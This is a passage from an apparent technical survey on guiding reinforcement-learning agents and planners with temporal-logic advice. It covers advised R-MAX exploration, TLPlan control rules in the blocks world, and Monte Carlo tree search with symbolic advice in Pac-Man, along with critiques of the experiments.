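|---|---|---|---|
| at(key) | false | true | false |
| at(door) | false | false | false |
| F at(door) | open | open | open |
| X F at(door) | open | open | open |
| at(key) ∧ X F at(door) | false | open | false |
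| KD | open | open | open |

The algorithm starts with single propositions and works up to the whole formula. In the fifth row, for example, "false and open" gives false, while "true and open" stays open. When the agent reaches the door at instant 3, F at(door) becomes true at every instant, which makes KD true at instants 0 and 1. If the episode ends there, the algorithm settles the values that are still open.

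Brindise and colleagues prove that every true or false value the algorithm assigns is correct, but not that it assigns each value as early as possible. The contradiction φ ∧ ¬φ, for example, stays open as long as φ does. The algorithm may also revise the values for all earlier instants at each step, so in the worst case its total work grows with the square of the episode's length.

To compare episodes, Brindise and colleagues shorten each row by merging repeated values, so that false, false, true becomes false, true. They call the result a signature and say that merging preserves the order of events, but it does so only within a row. Suppose an agent visits A, later visits B, and then walks on until the episode ends. The rows for at(A) and at(B) both shorten to false, true, false, and the rows for F at(A), F at(B) and the whole formula all shorten to true, false. An agent that visits B before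 A has the same signature. The full table distinguishes the two agents, as do signatures from partway through the episode, when each agent has visited only one of A and B.

Brindise and colleagues suggest that an agent could use the record to look for new ways of doing a task, for instance by earning reward only for patterns of progress it has not produced before. So far they have published proofs, small worked examples and a Python prototype, but no experiments with a learning agent. Their proposed memory for such an agent holds the current time and the whole table, which grows at every step, whereas the key-and-door automaton only ever has three different state sets. They leave to future work the question of whether the extra detail improves exploration enough to justify the larger memory.

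## Advice that directs exploration

A state set records what the advice still requires, but not how to achieve it. An agent in u0 should go to the key, but the automaton does not show where the key is or which moves lead there. Toro Icarte and colleagues add a rough estimate of distance, which changes the order in which their adapted version of the R-MAX learning agent tries things out.

### Optimism about untried actions

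Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-max*, describe an agent that starts with a very optimistic model of its environment. In this model, every action in every state earns the largest possible reward, Rmax, and leads to an imaginary state where every action earns Rmax again. The agent follows the best plan it can make with the model. Once it has tried an action in a state often enough, it marks that state-action pair as known and replaces the optimistic entry with what it observed. They state the algorithm for games against an opponent, and *Learning to Coordinate Efficiently* (2011) gives the simpler version for MDPs.

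The agent needs no separate rule for when to explore. Unknown transitions look so good that the best plan usually leads to one, and the agent learns by following it. If the best plan leads to no unknown transition, the model is accurate about everything on the plan's route, so the agent will earn roughly what it expects. No other plan can be much better in reality, because the model overestimates the value of everything unknown.

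Brafman and Tennenholtz use this argument to prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's average reward comes within 2ε of the best achievable. The number of steps this takes is polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions, 1/ε, 1/δ and T, the number of steps the best policy needs before its average reward settles to within ε of its long-run value.

The polynomial bound can still be enormous. The proof requires the agent to try each transition more than (4|S|T·Rmax/ε)³ times, where |S| is the number of states. With 2,500 states, a T of 100 and an ε of one tenth of Rmax, that is more than 10²¹ tries per transition. The proof requires so many because an action that usually works may fail the first few times. In a deterministic world, where an action always has the same result in the same state, one try is enough.

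If Rmax is large enough, the agent in the grid world repeatedly walks to the nearest unknown transition and tries it. This maps the grid efficiently, but the agent is slow to find a key at the far end.

### The background knowledge function

To act on "get the key", an agent needs some idea of which moves bring it closer to the key. Toro Icarte and colleagues provide this with a background knowledge function, h_B(s, a, ℓ). It estimates how many more actions the agent will need, after taking action a in state s, before the literal ℓ (a proposition or its negation) first becomes true.

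For the grid world, they wrote the function by hand:

h_B(s, a, at(c)) = horizontal distance to c + vertical distance to c + Δ

Δ is −1 if the action points towards c, and 1 if it does not. If the key is three squares to the agent's right, the estimate is 3 − 1 = 2 for moving right and 3 + 1 = 4 for moving left, up or down. The function does not account for walls, so the estimate for moving right is 2 even if a wall blocks the way.

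The estimate for a negation such as ¬at(nail1) is 1 if the action would put the agent on nail 1, because the agent would then need one more action to get off. Otherwise the estimate is 0.

The conditions on an automaton's edges can combine several literals. In that case, the estimate for "ψ and χ" is the larger of the estimates for ψ and χ, and the estimate for "ψ or χ" is the smaller of the two.

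If the agent is two actions from object A and five from object B, the estimate is 2 for "at A or at B", because the agent can choose the easier half, and 5 for "at A and at B", because an "and" takes at least as long as its harder half. The estimate for an "and" can be much too low. For example, if A and B are on different squares, the agent can never be at both, but the estimate is still 5. There is no rule for "not" in front of a compound formula, so the program first rewrites each condition in disjunctive normal form, as an "or" of "and"s of literals.

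The function uses the coordinates of every object the advice can mention, including objects the agent has never been near. Toro Icarte and colleagues believe that such a function should be fairly easy to write or learn for many applications, because it handles only one literal at a time. This is clearly true in a grid with known coordinates, but for a robot in an unfamiliar house, the location of the key may be the hardest thing to find out.

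### The guidance formula and the warning formula

At each point in an episode, the program derives two formulas from the automata and their current state sets. The guidance formula describes what would count as progress, and the warning formula describes what must hold on the next step for the agent to avoid a dead end.

The guidance formula uses only useful edges. An edge from q to q′ is useful if q is not an accepting state and some path leads from q′ to an accepting state without passing through q. In the key-and-door automaton, the edge from u0 to itself is not useful, because any path onward starts at u0. The edge from u0 to u1 is useful, and its condition is at(key). The program joins the conditions on all useful edges, from every automaton, with "or", so progress on any part of the advice counts. At the start of "get the key, then go to the door", the guidance formula is at(key), and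 the program ranks each action by ĥ(s, a), its estimate for this formula, with lower values being better.

To build the warning formula, the program uses "or" to join the conditions on all edges out of each automaton's current states. It then joins the results for all the automata with "and", because the agent has to avoid a dead end in every one. The key-and-door automaton can always stay in u0, so it adds no restriction. The automaton for "avoid nails" adds the condition "not on any nail". An action goes into W, the set of actions to put off, if its estimate for the warning formula is not 0. A step onto nail 1 has an estimate of 1, so it goes into W.

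By the definition of a useful edge, the edge from u0 to u1 still counts as useful after the agent reaches the key. The state set is then {u0, u1}, and the edge from u1 to u2 is useful too, so the guidance formula becomes at(key) ∨ at(door). The min rule scores each move by whichever object is nearer. Taken literally, this would keep the agent trying out moves around the key's square before it set off for a distant door. In the experiments the agent soon got from the key to the door, so the program presumably stops measuring the distance to a key that the agent has picked up. Advice to visit two rooms in order would need another remedy, since the agent can't pick up a room. One option is to drop the instruction that the agent has already carried out, as LTL2Action does.

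### The algorithm, line by line

Toro Icarte and colleagues give the whole method as 20 lines of pseudocode.

| Lines | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The inputs are the states, the actions, the labelling function, h_B, the advice, the number of tries C after which a transition counts as known, and the number of training steps N. |
| 2–5 | The program creates an empty model, sets the count of tries for every transition to zero and marks every transition as unknown. |
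| 6 | The step counter starts at zero, there is no plan yet, and the agent is at its starting state. |
| 7–8 | The program repeats lines 8 to 19 until the agent has taken N steps. |
| 9–10 | If the episode has ended, or the agent can't reach any unknown transition from its current state, the agent goes back to the start. |
| 11–12 | If the current plan doesn't cover the agent's state, the program makes a new plan, which leads to the unknown transition that the advice ranks first. |
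| 13–14 | The agent takes the action in the plan and observes the reward and the next state. |
| 15–16 | The program updates the model and adds one to the count for that transition. |
| 17–18 | If the agent has now tried the transition C times, the program marks it as known. |
| 19 | The next state becomes the current state. |
| 20 | After N steps, the program computes the best policy for the learned model and returns it. |

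Any working version must discard the plan once the target transition is known, as the original R-MAX does, but the pseudocode omits this step. Without it, an agent that tries to move into a wall would keep trying until training ended. The agent stays in the same state, which the old plan still covers, so by line 11 it keeps the plan.

Advice affects only line 12, where plain R-MAX would plan a route to the nearest unknown transition. With advice, the program picks the reachable unknown transition outside W with the lowest ĥ and breaks ties by distance. If every reachable unknown transition is in W, it applies the same rule to those.

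Suppose the advice is "get the key and avoid nails", and the agent can reach four unknown transitions:

| Unknown transition | Steps to get there | ĥ | In W? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 7 | no |
| B | 12 | 5 | no |
| C | 20 | 5 | no |
| D | 3 | 2 | yes, it leads onto a nail |

Plain R-MAX tries A, since the agent is already there. The advised agent instead walks 12 steps to B. It doesn't try D, which seems to lead almost to the key, until it has tried A, B, C and any other unknown transitions outside W that these open up.

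The agent can recover from a wrong estimate. If a wall blocks B, the agent finds this out on its first try, B becomes known, and the program moves on to the next candidate. But if a long wall stands in front of the key, the agent may need many such tries, because the squares along the wall all look close to the key.

Toro Icarte and colleagues describe the same idea on a poster in terms of assumed rewards. An unknown transition has an assumed reward of Rmax if no other has a lower ĥ, and 0 otherwise. Actions in W have 1,000 added to their ĥ, which ranks them behind every action outside W because the largest distance on the 25-by-50 map is 73 squares. The program uses the assumed rewards only for planning, and replaces each one with the real reward once the agent has tried the transition.

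The advised agent also differs from the original R-MAX by not trying to earn reward during training. It heads for an unknown transition whenever it can reach one, regardless of the effect on its reward. It uses what it has learned about rewards only to compute a policy at the end.

### Why bad advice can't remove the best policy

Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that in any MDP with deterministic transitions, the algorithm returns an optimal policy after some number of steps, N₀. This holds for any advice and any background knowledge function, even if both are wrong.

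The proof has three steps. In a deterministic world, trying a transition once reveals exactly what it does, so the model is correct about every known transition. The agent keeps heading for unknown transitions as long as it can reach any, and there are finitely many, so it eventually knows every transition it can reach from the start. Its model of those transitions is then complete and correct, and the agent can use it to compute the best policy.

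Advice can't interfere with this because it only reorders a list. Transitions in W go to the back of the list but stay on it. In line 20, the program computes the final policy from the learned transitions and rewards, without using the advice.

The proof gives no value for N₀, but we can derive a rough upper limit. With C = 1, the agent never needs to take more than |S| − 1 known transitions to reach an unknown one. It therefore learns at least one new transition every |S| steps, and needs at most |S| × |S| × |A| steps in all, where |A| is the number of actions. For a map with 2,500 states and four actions, that is 25 million steps. In practice the agent needs far fewer, but the theorem does not rule out very bad advice wasting a large number of steps.

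When outcomes are random, the first step of the proof fails because a few tries give only an estimate of the probabilities. In their 2017 paper, Toro Icarte and colleagues claimed that the algorithm would still converge to a near-optimal policy, citing the original R-MAX result. In the 2018 paper, they said only that they expected this and that the question needed further investigation.

The caution is justified, because Brafman and Tennenholtz's argument doesn't carry over directly. In their algorithm, the agent follows the best plan in the optimistic model, and that plan accounts for how likely the agent is to reach each unknown transition. The advised agent instead heads for the transition with the lowest ĥ. If it can reach that transition only through a very unlikely slip, it might spend most of its training trying to do so while easier and more valuable transitions remain unknown.

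### The nail map

In the first experiment, on the 25-by-50 map, Toro Icarte and colleagues tested each piece of advice in 20 independent trials of up to 20,000 steps. Every 100 steps, they paused training, computed the best policy from what the agent had learned, and measured its reward. They report the median reward, scaled so that 1 is the reward of the best policy found on the map.

They compared plain R-MAX with five pieces of advice:

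- get the key
- get the key and then go to the door
- avoid nails and holes
- get the key, then go to the door, and avoid nails and holes
- go to every nail

Agents with advice quickly found a policy that followed it, then improved slowly until they reached the optimum. Better advice led to better early policies. Plain R-MAX did badly at first because it maps the area around the start before it gets near the door. But it reached the optimal policy sooner than agents with the advice "get the key" or "get the key and then go to the door".

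The advised agents were slower in the end because they passed over nearby unknown transitions. In the example with four transitions, the agent takes 12 steps over known ground to reach B and learns nothing on the way. It may later have to walk back to try A. Plain R-MAX tries A at once and wastes no steps. An agent has to know nearly the whole map to be certain of the best route, and it can explore the map with less walking by visiting the nearest unknown transition first. Toro Icarte and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between learning the model quickly and moving towards promising states. Advice therefore suits someone who needs a usable policy early, while someone who can let training run until the map is complete may be better off without it.

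Agents with the misleading advice "go to every nail" still recovered and found an optimal policy. The advice attracts an agent to a move only until the agent has tried it once. The 2017 paper used a different map, and its misleading advice was to go to a place far from any optimal route. The results were similar, but Toro Icarte and colleagues left them out for lack of space.

This is a mild test of bad advice. Plain R-MAX can learn the whole map within the 20,000 steps, so a misled agent has time to do the same. Following bad advice also harms the agent only by using up steps, because the measurements include only the reward of the policy it would use if training stopped.

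### The four-room maps

The second experiment uses the ten random four-room maps. Nails, holes and walls each had a one-in-nine chance of appearing in any square. The generator then placed a key and three cookies in each room and made sure the agent could reach every key, cookie and door. The agent starts in the top left corner of the first room, and the red door is in the far wall of the last one. For each piece of advice, Toro Icarte and colleagues ran five trials on each map and report the median over all 50.

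| Advice | Result within 50,000 training steps |
|---|---|
| none (plain R-MAX) | never reached the last door |
| for every key, get it and then go to a door | always fell into a hole before reaching its target |
| avoid nails and holes | better than either of the above |
| keys and doors, and avoid nails and holes | among the best |
| keys and doors, avoid nails and holes, and get all the cookies | among the best |

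The first result follows from the size of the problem. Up to ten million states with four actions each give about 40 million transitions, so in 50,000 steps the agent can try at most one in 800. The convergence theorem still applies, but the agent gets nowhere near N₀, and its success depends entirely on which transitions it tries first.

The advice about keys and doors prioritizes the right transitions but leads the agent into holes. An agent that crosses 25 squares without knowing where the holes are has only about a 5% chance of avoiding them all. Each fall teaches it about only one state. When the agent eats a cookie, its state changes, so every transition on the map becomes unknown again, including the step into a hole it has already fallen into.

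Advice to avoid holes prevents this because h_B contains the position of every hole. An advised agent can therefore put off stepping into a hole that it has never seen in any state. Plain R-MAX lacks this information, so the comparison measures the benefit of advice and a map together. A fairer baseline would be an agent that has the same coordinates and heads for the red door by straight-line distance, without a formula. Toro Icarte and colleagues did not test such an agent. But the agent with only key-and-door advice also had h_B and still failed. The map alone is therefore not enough, because the advice determines which parts of it the agent uses.

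Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that the agent still has to turn the advice into moves and deal with cases where the advice doesn't fit. For example, "Get all the cookies" can draw the agent towards a cookie just behind the wall of the next room, because the distance estimate ignores walls and makes the cookie look close.

No agent received misleading advice on these maps. To recover from bad advice, an agent needs enough time to try everything else, and even plain R-MAX runs out of time here. An agent that began by visiting every nail in four rooms would probably not reach the last door within 50,000 steps. A score of 1 also means less here, because it represents the best policy any agent found, which may not be optimal.

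### Worlds with random outcomes

No one appears to have published a test of the R-MAX variant in a world with random outcomes. In the 2018 paper, Toro Icarte and colleagues call their restriction to deterministic maps a limitation and leave such tests to future work. They did test advice in a random version of the nail map, but used Strehl and Littman's MBIE-EB algorithm instead.

MBIE-EB has no sharp line between known and unknown transitions. It gives each transition a bonus of β/√n, where n is the number of tries and β is a constant, so the bonus after 100 tries is a tenth of what it was after one. It also starts with a high estimate for every action. To add advice, Toro Icarte and colleagues mix this starting value with the distance estimate:

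initial value = α · (−ĥ(s, a)) + (1 − α) · Rmax/(1 − γ)

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the advice. While exploring, the agent also replaces each observed reward R with (1 − α)R − α. With α at 0.9, the reward for stepping on bare floor is still −1, but the reward for stepping on a nail is −1.9 instead of −10. The total reward then depends mostly on the number of steps, so the agent would cross a nail to save a single step. This change to the rewards doesn't fade with experience, so the agent has to go back to the real rewards when training ends to be sure of the best policy.

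In the talk's version of the map, each move fails with probability 0.2. Over 15,000 steps, advice improved the agent's performance, even when it was incomplete. Worse advice led to worse early results, but the agent recovered from the advice "go to every nail". These findings match those from the deterministic case, but they come from one small map and no theorem supports them.

In *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Objectives*, Kantaros and Wang (2024) ran larger tests with random outcomes. As in Bagatella and colleagues' work, the formula is the task, and the agent earns its reward by satisfying it. The agent normally takes the action it currently estimates to be best. When it explores, it picks either a random action or the one most likely to advance the automaton.

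To find that action, the program looks for squares that would move the automaton one edge closer to an accepting state, then computes a shortest path to one of them on the map the agent has learned so far. The designer therefore doesn't need to supply a distance function, and the paths go around any walls the agent has discovered. However, the program can't give guidance until the learned map contains such a path.

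The experiments used grids of up to 50 by 50 squares, on which a move reached the intended square 70% to 80% of the time. One task was to visit several squares, two of them in a fixed order, without touching obstacles. After 100,000 training episodes on the largest grid, agents that explored at random or by either of two other standard methods had learned policies that almost never completed the task. Agents with a moderate bias towards the formula completed it with probability 0.58 or 0.71, depending on how the bias changed over time. For a longer task with five places to visit, the figures were 0.55 and 0.64, compared with less than 0.05 for the other methods. In the shorter task, agents that explored at random soon caught up with the biased agents on the two smaller grids.

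The agent with the strongest bias failed on the largest grid in both tasks. Kantaros and Wang think it kept to one promising path and explored too little of the rest. Toro Icarte and colleagues had similarly warned that an agent that follows its advice too closely may converge more slowly. Kantaros and Wang's experiments can't show whether an agent recovers from a bad formula, because in their setting the formula determines the reward.

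A more recent test does use formulas as advice, separately from the reward. In *Learning Symbolic Temporal Advice for Guiding Reinforcement Learning*, Skaisgiris, Veronese and Meli apply them to RockSample, a standard problem in which a rover collects rocks on a grid. A valuable rock earns 20 points, a worthless one loses 20, and leaving the grid earns 10. The rover can't see which rocks are valuable, so it relies on a sensor that is less reliable at a distance.

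Their agent uses Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, without building a model. When the agent explores, it favours actions that bring the advice automata closer to acceptance. The advice also scales up the estimated values of those actions, by an amount that shrinks during training. In tests on grids of 5, 10 and 15 squares a side, with results averaged over five maps and eight runs, agents with temporal advice learned faster and ended with higher rewards than agents without it. The gap was widest on the larger grids.

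Skaisgiris and colleagues also tried rules that ignore the order of events, and rules that recommend repeating an action for some time. Agents given either kind of rule did worse than agents given no advice, even though both kinds had helped planners in earlier work.

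## Advice that directs a planner's search

A planner already has a model of its world, so it can predict what an action will do without trying it. Its difficulty is the number of plans it could examine. With four actions available at each step, there are about a million ten-step plans and about a trillion twenty-step plans. Advice can reduce the number of plans the planner examines or improve its estimate of which ones are good.

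### Pruning partial plans in TLPlan

Bacchus and Kabanza's planner TLPlan searches forwards from the starting state and attaches a control formula to each state in the search. When it reaches a state that satisfies the goal, it returns the plan. Otherwise it updates the state's formula by progression. If the result is false, the planner abandons that state without searching beyond it. If not, it attaches the new formula to every state that one more action can produce, and continues from one of them.

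Bacchus and Kabanza argue that forward search is easier to control than the alternatives, although it had fallen out of favor among planning researchers when they wrote. A forward planner has a complete description of every state it reaches, so it can check most formulas by looking up facts, without proving anything.

Their main example is the blocks world, a standard test problem in which a robot hand rearranges towers of blocks on a table, one block at a time. A person doing this by hand soon notices that a tower can be built from the bottom up. Once its lower part is right, there is no reason to take that part apart again.

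To write this as a formula that works for any arrangement of blocks, the designer needs a way to refer to the goal. TLPlan adds an operator for this purpose, so that GOAL(on(A, B)) is true when the goal requires A to be on B. With it, Bacchus and Kabanza define a good tower as one in which no block's position conflicts with the goal. The rule is then

G ∀x.(goodtower(x) → X(clear(x) ∨ ∃y.(on(y, x) ∧ goodtower(y))))

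Here goodtower(x) means x is the top block of a good tower, and clear(x) means x has nothing on it and is not in the robot's hand. If x is on top of a good tower now, after the next action x must either still be clear or have a block on it that makes a taller good tower.

The planner must also never put a block on a bad tower, because it will have to take that tower apart later. It must leave a block on the table until the block's destination is ready.

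Suppose B is on C, E is on A, and D is alone on the table. The goal is a single tower with D on A, A on B and B on C, and it doesn't mention E.

| Situation | Possible actions | Actions the rules allow |
|---|---|---|
| start | lift B off C, lift E off A, pick up D | lift E off A |
| holding E | put E on the table, on A, on B or on D | put E on the table |
| E on the table | lift B off C, pick up A, D or E | pick up A |
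| holding A | put A on the table, on B, on D or on E | put A on B, or back on the table |
| A on B | lift A off B, pick up D or E | pick up D |
| holding D | put D on the table, on A or on E | put D on A, or back on the table |

At the start, the tower rule forbids lifting B off C. The destination rule forbids picking up D because D belongs on A, and A is not yet in place. Putting A or D back on the table returns the planner to a state it has already examined, so it finds the six-action plan with almost no search.

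### Run times and problem sizes

Bacchus and Kabanza generated ten random problems of each size and ran TLPlan on a 200 MHz computer.

| Search method | Control rules | Result |
|---|---|---|
| breadth-first | none | 6 blocks is about the limit, and 7 take more than 1,000 seconds |
| breadth-first | all three | 18 blocks in 42 seconds on average |
| depth-first | all three | 100 blocks in about 8 minutes |

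The first two rows are the directly comparable ones, because breadth-first search always returns a shortest plan. Going from 6 blocks to 18 increases the number of possible arrangements on a table from 4,051 to about 6 × 10¹⁷.

Depth-first search returns the first plan it finds, however long. With all three rules, it never had to backtrack, and its plans are at most twice the shortest length. The rules therefore let the planner solve a hard search problem in polynomial time, as long as the user accepts a somewhat longer plan.

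Each rule contributed separately. The planner was faster with two rules than with only the rule about good towers, and faster still with three. The third rule did not change the plans.

The results were similar in other domains. Bacchus and Kabanza compared TLPlan with Blackbox, one of the best general planners of the time, on 30 problems about delivering packages by truck and aeroplane. TLPlan solved each in under 15 seconds. Blackbox took more than 70 seconds on all but one and up to 27 minutes on the hardest, and its plans were never shorter. In a puzzle about carrying objects in a briefcase, TLPlan took 0.05 seconds to plan how to collect six objects from six places, while IPP, another leading general planner, took 52 minutes.

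Doherty and Kvarnström used the idea in TALplanner, which has a different temporal logic for its control rules. In 1999 they reported that it was faster than TLPlan and used less memory in every domain they tested. TLPlan later won an award for "distinguished performance of the first order" at the AIPS-2002 planning competition, according to the project's own page, *TLPlan* (University of Toronto).

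### What a wrong rule costs

TLPlan is certain to find a plan only if its search method is complete and at least one plan for the problem satisfies the control formula. Bacchus and Kabanza leave it to the user to ensure the second condition. Their rules for the ordinary blocks world meet it and, according to Bacchus and Kabanza, don't eliminate any shortest plan.

A small change to the world can make the same rules wrong. Suppose the table has room for only three blocks and is filled by B, F and G. A is on B, and the goal is to have A on the table. Four actions would achieve this: pick up F, put it on G, lift A off B, and put A where F was. But the goal doesn't mention F or G, so each counts as a good tower, and the tower rule forbids picking either of them up. The planner can lift A off B but then has nowhere to put it, because the table is full and putting A on any other block would spoil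 a good tower.

TLPlan would report failure here, just as it does when a problem has no solution. The user could run it again without the rule, but on a large problem that search might never finish. A planner that gave rule-breaking plans a low priority, in line with Skaisgiris's preference for soft guidance, would eventually find the four-action plan.

Bacchus and Kabanza tested a table with three spaces and rewrote the definition of a good tower for it. Under the new definition, a block that the goal doesn't mention counts as well placed on the table only if every block that the goal requires on the table is already there. In the example, A is not on the table yet, so F doesn't count as well placed and the planner may move it.

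A rule can also exclude all the shortest plans while leaving longer ones. This is harder to notice because the planner still returns a correct plan.

### Are hand-written rules a fair advantage?

TLPlan receives rules for solving the problem, while Blackbox receives only a description of it. When TLPlan beats Blackbox, the result may therefore reflect the skill of the person who wrote the rules as much as the quality of the planner.

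Bacchus and Kabanza reply that this knowledge is the same kind of thing as a description of the actions, which every planner receives from a person. They see no reason to withhold the fact that good towers can stay if people already know it. They also compare TLPlan with other planners that were given control knowledge. Prodigy, which used 11 control rules for the blocks world, solved none of their random problems with more than 9 blocks. A system by Srivastava and Kambhampati, which turns similar knowledge into a customised planner, took about a minute on a 14-block problem, while TLPlan took 0.24 seconds.

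The objection then becomes one about the labour of writing the rules, and Bacchus and Kabanza's evidence on this is thinner. Undergraduates at the University of Waterloo wrote control rules for TLPlan as a course project, usually in their first AI course. One student's planner for car pools produced 50-step plans in about 60 seconds, and its rules pruned over 80% of the states that the search generated. Bacchus and Kabanza also found that ideas carry over between domains. For example, "Don't drive to a place where there is nothing to do" helps with packages, briefcases and car pools. But they say they have no definitive answer about how practical it is to write such rules, and they don't report how long the rules took to write.

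When the table has only three spaces, writing an effective rule can take a lot of work. A simple strategy is to move any block that can go straight to its final position. This works on small problems but less well on larger ones, because it doesn't guide the planner towards states where such a move is possible. The strategy that scales takes several pages of definitions, and Bacchus and Kabanza admit that it is approaching a program written for this one domain.

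Comparing TLPlan with and without its rules shows how much a planner can gain from a few sentences about its domain, because only the rules differ. The comparisons with Blackbox and IPP are less sound and don't show that TLPlan is a better general planner.

### Monte Carlo tree search

TLPlan assumes that every action has a known result. In many environments, actions have random results, so a planner can't fix a whole plan in advance. One common approach is to look ahead a fixed number of steps (the horizon), take the best first action, observe what happens, and plan again from there.

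Even a short horizon can contain too many futures to examine. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) examines a sample of them, and builds a tree whose root is the current state. It repeats four phases until it runs out of time:

- Selection: starting at the root, the planner moves down the tree, choosing an action at each node and drawing the next state at random according to the model.
- Expansion: when it reaches a state that is not in the tree yet, it adds a node for it.
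- Simulation: it plays random actions from the new node up to the horizon, usually several times, and averages the rewards. This is the node's first estimated value.
- Backpropagation: it updates the average reward and the number of visits for every node and action on the path back to the root.

In the selection phase, the planner has to balance actions that have done well so far against actions it has hardly tried. A standard method chooses the action with the highest value of

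average reward + C · √(ln N / n)

where N is the number of visits to the node, n is the number of times the planner has tried the action there, and C is a constant. Suppose C is 0.5 and the planner has visited a node 100 times. It went left 80 times with an average reward of 0.6, and right 20 times with an average of 0.5. The scores are 0.72 for left and 0.74 for right, so it goes right, although left has done better.

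### Advice for selection and advice for simulation

Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and Raskin (2020), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search guided by Symbolic Advice for MDPs*, add advice to two of the search's phases. The advice can be any logical formula that is true or false of a finite path, including an LTL formula over finite traces. They test the advice "never touch a ghost" on a version of the video game Pac-Man, in which a player eats food pills in a maze while ghosts wander.

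Suppose a ghost stands near a junction and Pac-Man could go left. If he does, the ghost catches him unless it then goes up. The path on which the ghost goes up satisfies the advice, but Pac-Man can't make the ghost take it. Going left is therefore compatible with the advice but doesn't guarantee that the advice will be satisfied. The two phases treat this move differently.

Selection advice allows only actions that guarantee compliance whatever the ghosts do. To check an action a₀ three steps ahead, the planner has to decide whether

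∀s₁ ∃a₁ ∀s₂ ∃a₂ ∀s₃: the path a₀ s₁ a₁ s₂ a₂ s₃ satisfies the advice

In words, for every state s₁ that a₀ could lead to, Pac-Man has some reply a₁ such that, for every state s₂ that could follow, he has a reply a₂ that avoids the ghosts in every possible s₃. Going left fails this test because the ghost catches him in one possible s₁. If every action fails, the planner considers them all. The program represents positions and moves as true-or-false variables and writes the rules of the game as clauses, such as "if Pac-Man is here and moves up, he is there on the next step". It passes the resulting formula to a solver for quantified Boolean formulas, which are formulas of ordinary logic with "for every" and "there is" in front of the variables.

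Simulation advice changes only the random play that gives a new node its first value. The planner samples from the paths that satisfy the advice, including those that satisfy it only by luck. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues draw these paths almost uniformly, using a sampling tool built on a solver for ordinary Boolean formulas. Generating random paths and discarding those that violate the advice is simpler, but slow if few paths satisfy it.

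This makes the estimates optimistic. If three of four random paths from a position end in a collision with a ghost, the planner averages only the rewards of the fourth. The optimism may well be useful, because Pac-Man won't move at random when he gets there, and a good player would avoid many of those collisions.

Selection advice is effectively a hard constraint, because when at least one action passes the test, the planner never explores those that fail. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues note that a shield could serve as selection advice. Simulation advice is closer to advice in Toro Icarte and colleagues' sense, because it leaves every action available.

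### When the convergence guarantee survives

Without advice, the expected error in MCTS's estimate of the root's value is at most of order (ln n)/n after n iterations, and the probability of choosing a suboptimal first action tends to zero. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues prove that both results still hold with advice if the selection advice meets two conditions.

The advice must be strongly enforceable, which means the planner can follow it by restricting its own actions and always has at least one action left. In the pruned tree, each action then keeps either all its possible outcomes or none. If the advice could remove individual outcomes, the planner might delete the state where the ghost catches Pac-Man, keep the one where it doesn't, and conclude that going left is safe.

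The advice must also leave an optimal strategy available from every state. Otherwise the search converges to the best of the remaining strategies, and more iterations won't help. Pruning rules in TLPlan carry the same risk.

The theorem holds for any simulation advice, even wrong advice. Each simulation supplies only the first estimate for a node, so its influence fades as the planner returns to the node and adds more estimates. But this takes many visits, and in a tree of 100 nodes, the planner has visited many of them only once or twice. Bad simulation advice could then easily lead it to a bad move.

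"Never touch a ghost" meets the second condition if the penalty for losing is so large that a risky action is always worse on average than a safe one. In the tested game, contact loses 500 points and a pill earns 10. A 1% risk of contact lowers the expected score by 5 points, plus the expected loss of points Pac-Man would have earned later. It isn't obvious that he should refuse that risk when he could gain a pill. The theorem may not apply exactly to the experiments, and even if it does, it would imply little about their results with so few iterations.

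### The Pac-Man experiments

The smaller maze is 9 by 21 squares and has about 10¹⁶ reachable states. The larger one, the classical maze, is 27 by 28 and has about 10²³. Each move subtracts 1 point, a win adds 500, and a game that lasts 300 steps is a draw. A random ghost picks any legal move, while a directional ghost moves towards Pac-Man 90% of the time.

The planner looked 10 steps ahead. For each move it ran 100 iterations, with 100 simulated paths from every new node. Because the quantified formulas take a lot of computation to solve, the selection advice guaranteed safety for only three steps. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues ran 100 games with each setting. They also had people play, and let them slow the game down so that reaction speed would not matter.

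| Maze and ghosts | Player | Wins | Losses | Draws | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 by 21, four random | MCTS | 17% | 59% | 24% | −215 |
| | with selection advice | 25% | 54% | 21% | −146 |
| | with simulation advice | 71% | 29% | 0% | 292 |
| | with both | 85% | 15% | 0% | 469 |
| | people | 44% | 56% | 0% | 58 |
| 9 by 21, one directional and three random | MCTS | 11% | 85% | 4% | −340 |
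| | with selection advice | 16% | 82% | 2% | −291 |
| | with simulation advice | 27% | 70% | 3% | −147 |
| | with both | 33% | 66% | 1% | −92 |
| | people | 24% | 76% | 0% | −166 |
| 27 by 28, four random | MCTS | 1% | 10% | 89% | −183 |
| | with both | 95% | 5% | 0% | 517 |

Simulation advice accounted for most of the difference, which the small search tree may explain. With at most 100 nodes, the planner depends heavily on its first estimates, and a random walk among four ghosts is a poor way to estimate how good a position is.

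The advice contains almost no information that plain MCTS lacks. Both versions have the same model of the maze and the ghosts, and the 500-point penalty already discourages contact. The advice mainly directs the planner's limited search toward paths worth exploring. This makes the comparison a cleaner test of search guidance than the R-MAX experiments on the four-room maps, where the advised agent also had the coordinates of every hole.

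Plain MCTS took about 200 seconds per move, and adding both kinds of advice roughly tripled that. When Busatto-Gaston and colleagues gave plain MCTS as much time as the advised version in the smaller maze with random ghosts, its win rate rose from 17% to 26%, still far below the advised version's 85%. With fewer iterations and simulations, the advised planner took 5 seconds per move on a laptop and won 76% of its games.

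The planner clearly beat the human players when all the ghosts moved randomly. With a directional ghost, the planner won 33% of games and the humans won 24%, a difference that could be due to chance in samples of about 100 games. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues report no human results for the larger maze.

These experiments used only sensible advice, so they don't show how much worse a planner would perform if its advice forbade the best moves, or if its simulation advice favoured bad ones.

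### Training a network to replace the advice

In *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS*, Chakraborty, Busatto-Gaston and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks to imitate advised search, because the solvers make it slow. They also changed the selection advice so that the planner computes the highest probability of avoiding the ghosts for the next eight steps after each action and keeps only the actions with the best probability, rather than checking whether an action guarantees safety. This still guides the search when no action is completely safe.

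Storm, a program that computes such probabilities exactly, can do this because the food pills are irrelevant to safety. Leaving them out reduces the smaller maze from about 10¹⁶ states to 10⁷. Even so, Storm adds 8 seconds to each decision, so the planner can use it only at the root of the tree.

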